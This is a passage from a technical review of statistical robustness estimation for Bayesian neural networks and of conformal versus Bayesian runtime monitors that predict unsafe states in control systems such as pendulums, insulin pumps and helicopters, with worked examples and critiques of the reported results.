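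The tests used sequences of images, some of which the experimenters had deliberately corrupted. Clemont found violations in all the image tests, including those of networks trained to be robust, although these networks had fewer. Because of the corruption, the violation rates do not estimate how often such pairs would occur in ordinary use.

An alarm proves that the classifier is not robust everywhere, but the absence of alarms is only weak evidence of robustness, since the monitor cannot detect a fragile input until a close neighbour arrives. The choice of distance also affects which violations the monitor detects. In most of the tests with semantic distance, the violation rate fell as the corruption became more severe. Gupta and colleagues suspect that heavy corruption moves an image so far from the original that the pair no longer counts as similar, in which case the monitor raises no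 alarm when the label changes.

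## Estimating the robustness of Bayesian neural networks

In this section, "robustness" means worst-case perturbation robustness, meaning that no input within a given region around the original changes the network's output. A network with fixed weights is either robust or not, but for a Bayesian neural network robustness is a probability, because the answer can vary with the weights drawn from its posterior. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimated this probability by sampling weights from the posterior and testing each resulting network.

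### Two definitions

Let $x^*$ be the current input and $T$ a region of inputs around it, such as all images whose pixels differ from those of $x^*$ by at most a fixed amount. Write $\sigma(f^w(x))$ for the class probabilities that a network with weights $w$ assigns to $x$. Cardelli and colleagues first define the probability, given the training data $\mathcal{D}$, that these class probabilities move by more than $\delta$ somewhere in $T$:

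$$p_1 = P\big(\exists x \in T : \|\sigma(f^w(x^*)) - \sigma(f^w(x))\| > \delta \,\big|\, \mathcal{D}\big).$$

Only the weights are random here, so $p_1$ captures model uncertainty. Their other definition concerns the label:

$$p_2 = P\big(\exists x \in T : m(x^*) \neq m(x) \,\big|\, \mathcal{D}\big).$$

The label $m(x)$ is drawn at random from the class probabilities, so $p_2$ captures data uncertainty as well as model uncertainty. A low value of either means high robustness.

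Suppose every plausible network gives a blurred traffic sign a 55% chance of being a speed limit and a 45% chance of being a warning, and these figures stay the same throughout $T$. Then $p_1$ is zero, but $p_2$ is high because two labels drawn independently with these chances differ about half the time.

Both definitions allow each network to fail at a different point. If four equally likely networks each fail at one image in $T$, and these four images are different, the probability of failure is 1. But at each of these images, three of the four networks still give the original label, and the average prediction of all four may well be correct. The definitions therefore describe the individual networks in the posterior, while a deployed system would normally use their average prediction.

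### Drawing weights and checking each network

The procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a setting of the weights from the posterior or an approximation of it. The result is an ordinary network. For $p_2$, also draw a label for $x^*$.
2. Check whether any input in $T$ changes this network's class probabilities by more than $\delta$, or changes its label.
3. Record a 1 if such an input exists and a 0 if not.
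4. Repeat until the average of these records is precise enough.

Existing tools for ordinary networks can do the check. A verification algorithm calculates the range of outputs the network can produce over the whole region and finds the worst input. A gradient-based attack searches for a harmful input by moving in the direction that most reduces the network's confidence. Attacks are faster, but a failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful input exists, so the average estimates only the share of networks that this attack can fool, which may be well below the true probability.

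Each record is a 0 or a 1, so the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound gives a sufficient number of draws in advance. For the estimate to be within $e$ of the true probability, except with probability $d$, it is enough to have

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/d)}{2e^2}.$$

With $e = 0.05$ and $d = 0.05$, the numerator is $\ln 40 = 3.689$ and the denominator is 0.005, so 738 draws suffice. Neither the number of weights nor the size of the region affects this figure. Raising the confidence by lowering $d$ to 0.01 increases the requirement only to 1,060 draws. Greater precision takes many more, because halving $e$ quadruples the number. With $d$ kept at 0.05, an error of 0.001 would take about 1.8 million draws.

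The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound has to cover the worst case, a true probability of one half, where the records vary most. Cardelli and colleagues use Massart's bound, which needs fewer draws when the probability is close to 0 or 1. Since this probability is unknown, their scheme computes a confidence interval for it after each draw, puts the least favourable value in the interval into Massart's bound, and stops once it has enough draws. They set $e$ and $d$ to 0.075, for which Chernoff–Hoeffding requires 292 draws. Their scheme needs at most 171 if the interval lies entirely below 0.1 and at most 181 if it lies entirely above 0.9. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, it would stop after just under 100 draws if every network gave the same answer.

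The form of Massart's bound used here assumes a confidence interval from a fixed number of draws, but the algorithm recomputes the interval after every draw and uses it to decide when to stop. The actual chance of a large error could therefore exceed the stated 7.5%, a problem that confidence sequences solve. The bound also requires independent draws. Variational inference and dropout supply these, but Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a chain in which neighbouring samples resemble each other.

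### Digits and traffic signs

The experiments used two classes of German traffic signs and MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. Cardelli and colleagues compared Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout. They used a network with one hidden layer of 512 units for the digits and a convolutional network with about 4.3 million weights for the signs.

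They applied the verification algorithm only to images of ones and sevens. Because the algorithm scales poorly, they let the disturbance affect only a small patch of each image. They varied the size of the disturbance and the tolerance $\delta$. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the probability of robustness fell gradually as the disturbance grew or the tolerance shrank. With variational inference, it also changed smoothly, but over a smaller range. With dropout, it fell abruptly from 1 to 0, as it would if the sampled networks were nearly identical.

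Attacks on 50 images from the full set of digits gave a similar pattern. The estimates for dropout clustered near 0 and 1, while those for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo lay closer to their mean. Dropout withstood weak attacks well but lost this advantage against strong ones. On traffic signs, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was the most robust method in every test, though it was sometimes less accurate than the other two.

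Cardelli and colleagues suggest that dropout underestimates model uncertainty, as other researchers had already observed without using attacks. They suspect that variational inference also underestimates it, though less, because it assumes normally distributed weights. This is plausible if Hamiltonian Monte Carlo came close to the exact posterior, but it may not have run long enough to do so. The digit network reached only about 87% accuracy, whereas ordinary networks of this size exceed 97%. Cardelli and colleagues also chose the dropout rate based on test set accuracy, so the methods were not approximating the same posterior. The experiment shows that the robustness estimate depends heavily on the inference method, but it is weaker evidence about which estimate is most accurate.

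### Sampling error and a wrong posterior

The guarantee is a frequentist statement about a Bayesian posterior probability, which depends on the prior, the model and the training data. If one repeated the sampling many times, at least a share $1-d$ of the estimates would be within $e$ of that probability. The guarantee does not establish that the posterior itself is right.

Let $p$ be the probability under the exact posterior, $p_q$ the probability under the approximation $q$ from which the draws come, and $\hat p$ the estimate. Then

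$$|\hat p - p| \le |\hat p - p_q| + |p_q - p|.$$

More draws shrink only the first term on the right. Suppose 20% of networks under the exact posterior have a harmful input in the region, but only 2% do under a dropout approximation. With 738 draws from the approximation, the estimate will almost always be below 7%, and with 100,000 it will be within about half a percentage point of 2%. The interval narrows around 2% instead of 20%, and the error can't be detected from the sample.

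An approximation that understates uncertainty makes estimates of the failure probability too extreme in both directions. If it concentrates on networks that happen to be fragile at a given input, the estimate is near 1. For a monitor, the dangerous inputs are those where the estimate is near 0 although a substantial share of the plausible networks fail.

Even with exact inference, robustness estimates would still depend on the choice of prior. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) compares four priors on a medical dataset, using attacks and versions of the two definitions above to measure robustness. With the usual Gaussian prior, the attack changed no sampled network's label in 58% of cases and changed every network's label in 15%. With one of the paper's new priors, which pushes most weights towards zero, the figures were 76%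 and 3%. The two models differed by only three correct predictions out of 114 test cases. Accuracy on ordinary data therefore gives little help in choosing between priors that lead to quite different robustness estimates.

There is also evidence that the standard posterior is often wrong. Bayesian networks tend to predict better when their posterior is more concentrated than Bayes' rule prescribes. Arnstad and colleagues describe this "cold posterior effect" as a sign that the prior or the likelihood is misspecified, though researchers disagree about the cause. The effect complicates the criticism of dropout, because a posterior narrower than the exact one may sometimes predict better.

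### Bounds and larger networks

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023) later removed the sampling error for some networks in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*. They surround each sampled setting of the weights with a box of similar settings, then calculate limits on the output that hold for all weights in the box and all inputs in $T$. If every output within those limits is acceptable, the posterior probability of the whole box counts as robust. Adding up the probabilities of such boxes, with a correction for overlaps, gives a lower bound on the probability of robustness, and boxes in which failure is certain give an upper bound. Both bounds are certain for the posterior the user supplies, but in the experiments that posterior came from variational inference or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, so the gap between $p_q$ and $p$ remains.

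The method was tested on an aircraft collision-avoidance system made of 40 small Bayesian networks, with the inputs divided into 1.8 million regions. In 74% of regions, it proved that more than 98% of the posterior gave the correct advice throughout the region. In about 20% of regions, it proved that less than 5% of the posterior did, and the remaining 6% of regions were undecided. The system's ordinary accuracy was 92%, so roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust.

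Computing a pair of bounds took 0.54 seconds with variational inference and 0.07 seconds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, but an MNIST image took about 25 seconds on one processor core. The bounds also loosen as networks get wider and deeper, and the number of boxes has to grow with the square of the number of hidden units. The largest network for which Wicker and colleagues obtained useful bounds had 471,000 weights and was trained specifically for robustness. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) introduced this training and reported the first non-trivial certificates for Bayesian networks.

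Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, return to sampling and draw both the weights and the perturbed inputs at random. They score each draw by the highest probability of a wrong class minus the probability of the right one, so a positive score is an error. They then estimate the average score over the worst share of draws, such as the worst quarter. For images of clothing with noisy pixels, the score averaged −0.19 over all draws but +0.89 over the worst quarter, so the overall average alone would have hidden a large group of confident errors. Both estimates are guaranteed to be within 0.1 of the true value.

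On MNIST, this method took 1 to 4 seconds, depending on the precision, while an earlier method took 25 seconds. Much of the speedup comes from not searching for the worst input, so the method can miss rare harmful perturbations, as can testing an ordinary network on randomly perturbed copies of an input.

None of these methods has been shown to work on networks of the size now in common use. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) tests only smaller networks, calls scalability a central open question, and names transformers and large language models as targets for future work.

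### Use at runtime

The 2019 procedure took an average of 120 seconds per image, so engineers can use it to compare networks before deployment but not to monitor a moving car. Most of that time goes to searching the region around the input for every sampled network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, recommend reserving certification for safety-critical or security-critical uses because it requires so much computation.

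A monitor can sample networks from the posterior without running the search. *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Wicker et al., 2019) measures the probability that a sampled network's steering angle lies close to the angle the controller has chosen. The same Chernoff–Hoeffding bound applies, but each sample needs only one run of the network. In the paper's simulator, the car slowed down and alerted the operator if this probability fell below 0.7, and braked and handed over control if it fell below 0.6. The car also slowed down if another measure of disagreement between the sampled networks was high.

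Without this monitor, the car always crashed in unfamiliar conditions with an obstacle 40 metres ahead. With it, the car avoided a collision in an estimated 90% of runs (±5 percentage points) and never stopped needlessly in the conditions it was trained for. Michelmore and colleagues chose the thresholds after watching how uncertainty rose as the car approached the obstacle, so the monitor may work less well for other kinds of obstacle. It also measures only whether the sampled networks agree about the current image, so it gives no warning when they all agree on a steering angle that slight noise would change.

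*When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (Denoodt and Hess, 2026) uses confidence sequences to decide how many draws each input needs. The rule Denoodt and Hess tested stops sampling when the lower bound on the leading class's probability exceeds the upper bound for every other class. They also give a rule, which they did not test, for deciding whether any class reaches a chosen probability. That rule would suit a monitor that warns of low confidence.

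A test of the method used 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, and an image classifier with a standard design. The method needed 49 draws and 0.25 seconds per image on average, compared with 0.81 seconds for a fixed 200 draws. Half the images needed at most 24 draws. About 10% were still undecided after 200 draws, and a monitor could treat these as warnings. Every decision the method reached matched the result of a separate run with 1,000 draws.

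That agreement is with the approximate posterior, which here is a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The trained network labels 79% of test images correctly, so the class that the method identifies with 95% confidence is presumably wrong for about one image in five. Denoodt and Hess's method controls the error from stopping after a finite number of draws and does not test robustness to perturbations.

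Other recent work aims to reduce the resources needed for each prediction. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) replaces repeated draws with one pass that carries probability distributions through the network. *A 185 TOPS/W/mm2 Bayesian Inference Engine with 640 aJ Write-Free FeFET GRNG* (2026) proposes a chip with a built-in random number generator, intended for search-and-rescue drones. It attributes the limited commercial use of Bayesian networks on small devices to the computing power and memory that sampling requires. Faster hardware would let a monitor take more draws in the time available, but the draws would still come from the same approximate posterior.

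## Predicting unsafe states: the two approaches compared directly

In neural predictive monitoring, the uncertainty is about the monitor's own neural network. Bortolussi and colleagues train a network to predict whether a system can reach an unsafe state within a time limit, then train a second classifier to reject predictions that are probably wrong. The systems they monitor, such as a pendulum on a cart or three connected water tanks, follow known equations and contain no neural network. The only uncertainty is whether the monitor's prediction matches the result of an exact calculation. Each prediction is a yes or a no that is either right or wrong, so perturbation robustness and the satisfaction margin do not apply.

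They built one version of the monitor with conformal prediction and two with Bayesian methods, and tested all three on the same six systems.

### Replacing a slow calculation with a network

The systems are hybrid automata, models in which some quantities change continuously while the system switches between distinct modes. In the water-tank model, the water levels change continuously and each pump is either on or off. A model checker can determine whether any path from the current state leads to an unsafe one, but it is too slow to run during operation. The study's model checker, dReal, took about four minutes to label 100 water-tank states.

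The network learns from states that a slow method has already labelled. Bortolussi and colleagues used dReal for the two systems whose current state does not fully determine their future, and a simulator for the other four. If dReal could not decide, they labelled the state unsafe. The conventional network they trained has only three hidden layers of ten units each and is wrong on fewer than 1% of new states. Some of these errors are false negatives, so the backup controller doesn't take over when it should. The rejection rule is meant to catch the network's errors. After a rejection, the system can switch to a fail-safe mode or run the model checker on that one state.

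### Confidence and credibility

The conformal version uses the common score for labels, 1 minus the network's probability, and converts it into a p-value, the share of cases with a score at least as high. With $n$ calibration scores $\alpha_i$ and a score $\alpha$ for the label in question,

$$p = \frac{\#\{i : \alpha_i \ge \alpha\} + 1}{n + 1}.$$

The 1 in the numerator counts the new state itself. Bortolussi and colleagues also break ties at random, which makes little difference unless many scores are equal. A low p-value means that few calibration states fit their true label as badly as the new state fits the label being tested.

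Suppose there are 99 calibration states, and the network gives a new state a probability of 0.8 for "unsafe" and 0.2 for "safe". The scores are then 0.2 for "unsafe" and 0.8 for "safe". If 14 calibration scores are at least 0.2 and one is at least 0.8, the p-values are 0.15 for "unsafe" and 0.02 for "safe". Credibility is the higher p-value, here 0.15. Confidence is 1 minus the lower p-value, here 0.98.

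Confidence and credibility describe how the conformal prediction set changes with the permitted error rate $\varepsilon$. The set contains every label whose p-value exceeds $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ it contains both labels, from 0.02 to 0.15 it contains only "unsafe", and at 0.2 it is empty. High confidence means that the alternative label fits badly, and low credibility means that even the predicted label fits badly, possibly because the state is unlike the training data.

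The conformal guarantee is weaker than Bortolussi and colleagues' informal description of confidence as the probability that the prediction is right. On average, the true label has a p-value of 0.02 or less for at most 2% of states, so at most 2% of all predictions are both wrong and have a confidence of 98% or more. The guarantee does not give the chance of error for any particular prediction with 98% confidence, and a limit of 2% is of little use for a network that is wrong less than 1% of the time.

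With only two labels, confidence and credibility also depend on a single number. If the network gives its preferred label a probability of $s$, the two scores are $1-s$ and $s$, so confidence and credibility never fall as $s$ rises. Apart from ties, they rank states in the same order as the network's own probability. Conformal prediction therefore adds no information about which predictions are more doubtful, though it puts the probability on a scale set by the calibration data. Bortolussi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the gap between the network's two probabilities detected errors poorly. That gap, $2s-1$, also ranks states in the same order, so the choice of cut-off probably caused the poor detection.

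### Learning which predictions to reject

The conformal version sets the cut-off with a support vector classifier, which fits the boundary with the widest margin between two groups of points. Each point is the confidence and credibility of one calibration state, labelled by whether the network's prediction for that state was wrong. Before computing these two values for a state, the method removes that state's own score from the calibration scores. The boundary can be curved, and the classifier allows some points to lie on the wrong side of it but penalises them.

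Because errors are rare, a classifier that accepted every prediction would be right more than 99% of the time. The penalties correct for this by weighting missed errors more heavily than needless rejections. If $n_e$ of the $q$ calibration states are errors, the penalty is $rq/(2n_e)$ for missing an error and $q/(2r(q-n_e))$ for rejecting a correct prediction. With 6,000 states, 30 errors and $r = 1$, these penalties are 100 and about 0.5. Raising $r$ to 2 changes them to 200 and about 0.25, which makes the rule stricter.

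*Neural Predictive Monitoring*, by Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, describes an earlier version that used only conformal prediction. It learned separate thresholds for false negatives and false positives, so a designer could concentrate on false negatives. It rejected any prediction whose confidence or credibility fell below the stricter threshold. On five systems, it missed an average of 1.4 out of 49.4 errors. The 2021 comparison treats both kinds of error alike, so its detection rate is the share of all the network's wrong predictions that the rule rejects.

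### The Bayesian versions

The Bayesian versions replace the conventional network with a Bayesian neural network of the same design. They approximate its posterior with either variational inference or Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and draw 100 settings of the weights from it. Each setting gives a probability that the state can lead to an unsafe one. The mean and variance of these 100 probabilities are the measure of uncertainty.

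Suppose four sampled networks give probabilities of 0.75, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The mean is 0.85 and the variance is about 0.006. If the probabilities were 1, 1, 1 and 0.4, the mean would be the same but the variance would be about 0.068. A rule that used only the mean would treat these two states alike, but a rule that also used the variance could accept the first prediction and reject the second.

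A Gaussian process classifier makes this decision. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Here, each function assigns a number to every combination of mean and variance, and a fixed formula converts that number into the probability that the network's prediction is wrong. Bayes' rule then gives more weight to functions that fit the network's known errors on the validation states, the same held-out states used for calibration in the conformal version. The exact posterior has no closed form, so Bortolussi and colleagues approximate it with a normal distribution.

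The monitor rejects a prediction if its estimated probability of being wrong exceeds a threshold. Bortolussi and colleagues choose the threshold that maximises the share of errors detected minus the share of correct predictions rejected. A threshold of 50% could be far too high, because even a doubtful prediction may have only a small chance of error.

### The experiment and its results

The unsafe states were:

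- a pendulum more than 45 degrees from vertical;
- blood glucose of 3.9 mmol/L or less in a model of an artificial pancreas;
- a car travelling at least 1 metre per second below its set cruising speed;
- a water level outside a given range in any of three tanks;
- a helicopter at or below ground level;
- a nerve cell whose voltage drops below its resting range.

The models have between two and 29 variables. For each system, Bortolussi and colleagues used 20,000 states to build the monitor (100,000 for the helicopter) and another 10,000 to test it. About 70% of the states for building the monitor trained the network, and the rest were used for the rejection rule. They repeated the experiment five times, each time with a new split and a retrained network, and averaged the results.

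Each cell in the table gives the number of wrong predictions in 10,000, the share of those errors that the rule detected, and the share of all predictions that it rejected.

| System | Conformal prediction | Variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 45 / 100% / 5.4% | 28 / 83.8% / 1.5% | 97 / 96.7% / 9.7% |
| Artificial pancreas | 36 / 100% / 5.0% | 70 / 97.2% / 5.4% | 165 / 96.7% / 9.3% |
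| Cruise controller | 12 / 100% / 3.6% | 75 / 91.2% / 3.7% | 184 / 98.0% / 7.8% |
| Water tanks | 19 / 100% / 4.4% | 42 / 74.9% / 1.1% | 187 / 93.3% / 6.6% |
| Helicopter | 57 / 97.2% / 6.1% | 263 / 84.2% / 13.6% | 234 / 91.6% / 16.0% |
| Spiking neuron | 21 / 100% / 4.0% | 153 / 85.8% / 6.0% | 131 / 99.2% / 21.8% |
| Average | 32 / 99.5% / 4.7% | 105 / 86.2% / 5.2% | 166 / 95.9% / 11.9% |

The number of wrong predictions that the monitor accepts matters most for safety. Over the 60,000 test states for all six systems, these results imply about 2 accepted errors with conformal prediction, 45 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 87 with variational inference.

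The paper's text gives slightly different averages for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with 95.27% of errors detected and 9.87% of predictions rejected. These match the table only without the spiking neuron, where the method rejected more than a fifth of predictions. The text also states that the Bayesian monitors always detect at least 85% of errors and are well over 98% accurate. In the table, variational inference detects less than 85% of errors on three systems, with a low of 74.92% on the water tanks, and both Bayesian networks are less than 98% accurate on the helicopter.

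The 100% detection rates are based on small numbers of errors. In a single test, catching all 12 errors on the cruise controller would give a one-sided 95% lower confidence bound of 78% for the true detection rate. Catching all 45 on the pendulum would give a bound of 94%. The five repetitions strengthen the evidence, but less than five independent tests would, because the retrained networks drew on the same pool of data.

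The rejection rates also depend on the test states, which were sampled either uniformly from the possible states or to balance safe and unsafe ones. A system in operation may spend most of its time far from danger, so a rule that rejects 5% of predictions on these test states could reject more or fewer in use.

All three versions are fast enough for many control systems. Making a prediction and deciding whether to trust it took 1.4 to 4 milliseconds with conformal prediction, 8 to 15 with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 13 to 31 with variational inference. Both Bayesian versions averaged 100 networks but ran on different software, which may explain the difference in their speeds. Building the monitor took about 3 minutes with conformal prediction and 11 with Bayesian methods. For the helicopter, it took 6.5 minutes with conformal prediction and two to three hours with Bayesian methods.

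### Active learning

A rejection rule can also show where the network needs more training data. In active learning, which takes place before deployment, the developer draws a large pool of new states (100,000 in this study) and keeps only those whose predictions the rule rejects as too uncertain. The simulator or model checker labels only these states, because labelling takes a lot of computation. The developer then divides the labelled states between the training set and the set used for the rejection rule, in the original proportions, and retrains both classifiers.

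The conformal version needs an extra step because its credibility values are unstable. The network is so accurate that most calibration scores are close to zero, so a tiny change in a new state's score can move it past many of them. For example, if half of the calibration scores lie below 0.001, a state whose score rises from 0 to 0.001 loses half its credibility, although the network's probability has dropped by only 0.1 percentage points. Two networks trained on the same data can therefore give the same state very different credibility. Before choosing new training states, Bortolussi and colleagues temporarily add rejected states to the calibration set to supply more scores above zero, then relearn the rejection rule.

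One round of active learning raised the average accuracy of the conventional networks from 99.68% to 99.82%. Rejection rates fell from 3.5–6.8% to 0.5–4.5%, and the rule still caught every error except on the helicopter. With variational inference, the average detection rate rose from 86% to 92% and the rejection rate fell from 5.2% to 2.4%. With Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the detection rate fell from 95% to 92%, but the network made fewer than half as many errors, so the number of undetected errors probably still fell. The results after retraining come from a single run.

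For comparison, Bortolussi and colleagues retrained the monitors with the same number of additional states chosen at random. This helped the conformal version little and made the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo version worse on the water tanks. Its accuracy fell from 97.5% to 91.9%, its detection rate fell from 96.8% to 52.6%, and the number of accepted errors rose from about 8 in 10,000 predictions to nearly 390. The inference settings had suited the original data but not the enlarged set. After they retuned the settings, accuracy reached 98.6% and detection 96.5%. The conventional networks used the same initial settings for every system and always exceeded 99% accuracy.

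A developer with enough labelled test states would notice such a collapse before deployment. But if Bayesian inference needs new tuning whenever the data change, each round of retraining takes more work. Bayesian inference was already slow on the helicopter, where a round took about 10 hours with variational inference and 15 hours with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, compared with 26 minutes with conformal prediction.

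Active learning also removes the conformal coverage guarantee, because it adds too many difficult states to the calibration set for that set to be exchangeable with the states the monitor encounters in use. The 2021 comparison claims to preserve the method's statistical soundness by adding new states of the same kind to both the training and the calibration set, but Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds after this step (*Neural Predictive Monitoring under Partial Observability*, 2021).

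Bortolussi and colleagues apply conformal prediction to the support vector classifier to add a guarantee for the rejection decision itself. They compare a possible error only with other known errors, because errors are so rare that a single ranking of all cases could give 95% coverage overall and still be wrong about every error. They reject a prediction only if "error" is the sole plausible label. On the artificial pancreas and the helicopter, this rule detected as many errors as the original one while rejecting fewer predictions, but only for certain values of $\varepsilon$. The best values were 0.057 for the pancreas and 0.03 for the helicopter, so a designer has to tune $\varepsilon$ for each system.

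### Unequal rejection rates

Bortolussi and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the frequentist approach "consistently outperforms the Bayesian one". The table supports this for the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, where the conformal version was more accurate, detected more errors and rejected fewer predictions on all six systems. Compared with variational inference, it did better on all three measures on four systems, but the results for the other two, the pendulum and the water tanks, are less clear.

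On the pendulum, the conformal version rejected about 537 states and caught all 45 of its network's errors. The variational inference version, whose network was more accurate, rejected about 146 states and caught about 23 of 28 errors. Their detection rates of 100% and 84% can't be compared fairly, because the conformal version rejected almost four times as many states, and any monitor can raise its detection rate by rejecting more predictions.

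The choice between the two versions depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. On the pendulum, the conformal version rejected about 370 more correct predictions and accepted four or five fewer errors, so it is the better choice if an accepted error does more harm than about 80 needless rejections. On the water tanks, the threshold is about 33. Many designers would choose the conformal version if an accepted error can cause a crash and a rejection only triggers a brief check, but they might not if every rejection stops the machine.

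The study doesn't report how many errors variational inference could catch at the same rejection rate as conformal prediction, which would be more informative, but the way Bortolussi and colleagues set the Bayesian threshold gives a clue. With 28 errors in 10,000 predictions, their criterion gives one missed error the same weight as about 356 needless rejections. If a lower threshold could have caught the remaining errors on the validation data with 80 rejections per error, the criterion would have selected it, so the Bayesian rule was not simply tuned to be lenient.

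However, at this error rate, only about 17 of the roughly 6,000 states in the pendulum's validation set were errors. The threshold may have separated those 17 well but missed slightly different errors in the test. The conformal rule also learned from few errors, about 27 on the pendulum and seven on the cruise controller. Settling the question would require plotting the detection rate against the rejection rate for each method.

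### Explaining the difference

Bortolussi and colleagues attribute the weaker Bayesian results to approximations at several stages. Variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo only approximate the posterior, the mean and variance omit some of the information in the sampled predictions, and the Gaussian process classifier is also approximate.

The loss of information in the mean and variance is probably not the main reason the rule based on them did worse. Confidence and credibility contain even less information, because both follow from a single probability, yet the rule that uses them did better. A larger difference is that, before any predictions were rejected, the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo networks made five times as many errors as the conventional ones, and the variational networks made three times as many.

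The prior may be part of the reason. A standard normal prior favours small weights, which tend to produce a gradual transition between "safe" and "unsafe". In these noise-free models the true boundary is sharp, and a network with larger weights can follow it more closely. Training details also matter. On the helicopter, the variational network was more accurate than the conventional one in the paper's preliminary comparison of classifiers (99.3% against 98.3%), but less accurate in the main experiment (97.4% against 99.4%).

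Because the study compares whole monitors, which differ in their networks, uncertainty measures and rejection classifiers, it can't isolate the effect of conformal prediction. One useful test would be to give the conventional network's raw probability to the same support vector classifier. If this worked equally well, the advantage would come from a more accurate network and a well-placed boundary. Another test would be to apply conformal prediction to the Bayesian networks' average predictions.

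The results also provide little evidence about calibration. The Gaussian process classifier gives each prediction a probability of being wrong, but Bortolussi and colleagues use this probability only to decide whether to reject the prediction. They don't compare it with how often the predictions are wrong, or report the coverage of the conformal prediction sets for the main experiment. A monitor can rank predictions well even if its probabilities are badly calibrated, so calibration needs a separate test.

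### Noise and partial observations

The experiment gave the monitor the exact state of the system. Bortolussi and colleagues expect Bayesian methods to do better when measurements are noisy or incomplete, and add that a Bayesian network's predictions typically vary more in regions without training data. That expectation is reasonable because noise creates data uncertainty that a Bayesian model can represent. But the resulting monitor would not necessarily catch more errors, especially if inference remains hard to tune.

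Cairoli, Bortolussi and Paoletti studied these conditions later in 2021, but only with conformal prediction. Their monitor receives a short history of noisy measurements, such as the helicopter's altitude without the other variables. One version predicts directly from the measurements. The other first reconstructs the sequence of states with a separate network, then predicts from that sequence. A further round of training adapts its two networks to each other. This second version was usually more accurate and rejected about 9% of predictions on average, compared with 11% for the direct version.

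Performance varied widely between systems. On the pendulum, where the monitor received only a noisy measure of energy, the direct version was 96.3% accurate, detected 93.5% of errors and rejected 27% of predictions. On the helicopter, it was 99.6% accurate, detected all errors and rejected 8.5% of predictions. The pendulum result was much worse than in the 2021 comparison, though the later study also used a stricter safety limit of 30 degrees and a different network.

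Cairoli and colleagues measured coverage on independent test cases and found it close to the nominal 95%. Such coverage can mean little when the classifier is already accurate. On a pair of coupled oscillators, the direct version was right 99.2% of the time, so a set containing only its predicted label would have had 99.2% coverage. The conformal sets had 95.7% coverage, and 95.7% of them contained exactly one label. Most of the others must have been empty. The method met its target largely by leaving out the predicted label in about one case in 25. An empty set may serve as a warning, but it gives the operator little information about whether the system is safe.

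After active learning, coverage on the oscillators rose to 98%. Cairoli and colleagues attribute such gains to more accurate predictions, since the share of sets with exactly one label also rose. But the accuracy of this version fell from 99.2% to 99.1%. The difficult states added to the calibration set probably raised the threshold, which turned empty sets into sets with one label and so increased both coverage and the share of one-label sets.

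Exchangeability failed when the test cases were overlapping stretches of the same trajectories, as they would be in operation. Coverage still stayed between 93.4% and 95.9%, but the rejection rule was less reliable, detecting between 82% and 100% of errors and rejecting between 4% and 32% of predictions. In a separate test with much stronger measurement noise on the water tanks, accuracy and error detection fell and the rejection rate rose. Cairoli and colleagues suggest using a rise in the rejection rate as a sign that conditions have changed.

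These tests did not include a Bayesian monitor, so the expected advantage under noise remains an open question. A 2023 tutorial by Cairoli and colleagues also covers only the conformal version when observations are partial. For full observations, it proposes combining the two approaches by applying conformal prediction to the Bayesian network's mean prediction and using the predictive variance to set the width of intervals for satisfaction margins. It contains no experiments comparing this combination with either method alone.

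## Predicting how far a requirement will be met

The monitors in the previous section output yes or no and rejected doubtful answers. A monitor can instead output an interval for the satisfaction margin, which shows how close the system may come to a violation. One family of monitors predicts the margin and calibrates the interval with conformal prediction. Another predicts the future trajectory with a Bayesian neural network and computes the interval from the spread of its predictions. Papers on both families call the margin "robustness", but neither family measures perturbation robustness.

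### The margin of one trajectory

Suppose an insulin pump has to keep a patient's blood glucose above 70 and below 180 mg/dL for the next 12 minutes, and the readings are 96, 88, 79, 74 and 77. The lowest reading, 74, is 4 above the lower limit, and the highest, 96, is 84 below the upper limit. The margin is the smaller gap, 4 mg/dL. STL also has the operator "eventually", which takes the highest margin over the period. If the requirement is that glucose exceeds 90 at some point in the 12 minutes, the margin is 6 mg/dL, from the first reading.

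This calculation needs the whole trajectory, which a monitor doesn't have when it must decide whether to warn. If the system is random, the same current state can lead to many trajectories with different margins. The monitor therefore has to predict a distribution of margins. If the 10% quantile of that distribution is zero, about one trajectory in ten violates the requirement.

### Predicting quantiles and correcting them

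Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, train a network to predict quantiles of the margin directly from the current state. To make the training data, they draw random states, simulate 50 futures from each and compute the margin of every future. The network then learns the 5% quantile, the median and the 95% quantile. For a quantile level $a$, a predicted quantile $q$ and an actual margin $y$, the training loss is

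$$L_a(y, q) = a\max(y-q,\,0) + (1-a)\max(q-y,\,0).$$

For the 5% quantile, the loss is 0.95 per unit when the prediction is too high and 0.05 per unit when it is too low. Raising the prediction slightly therefore increases the loss at a rate of 0.95 for futures below it and reduces the loss at a rate of 0.05 for futures above it. These effects balance when 5% of futures lie below the prediction, so the average loss is smallest at the true 5% quantile.

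The predicted 5% and 95% quantiles form a 90% prediction interval, but a network with limited data may get them wrong. Conformalized quantile regression corrects them with a calibration set. Each calibration case gets the score

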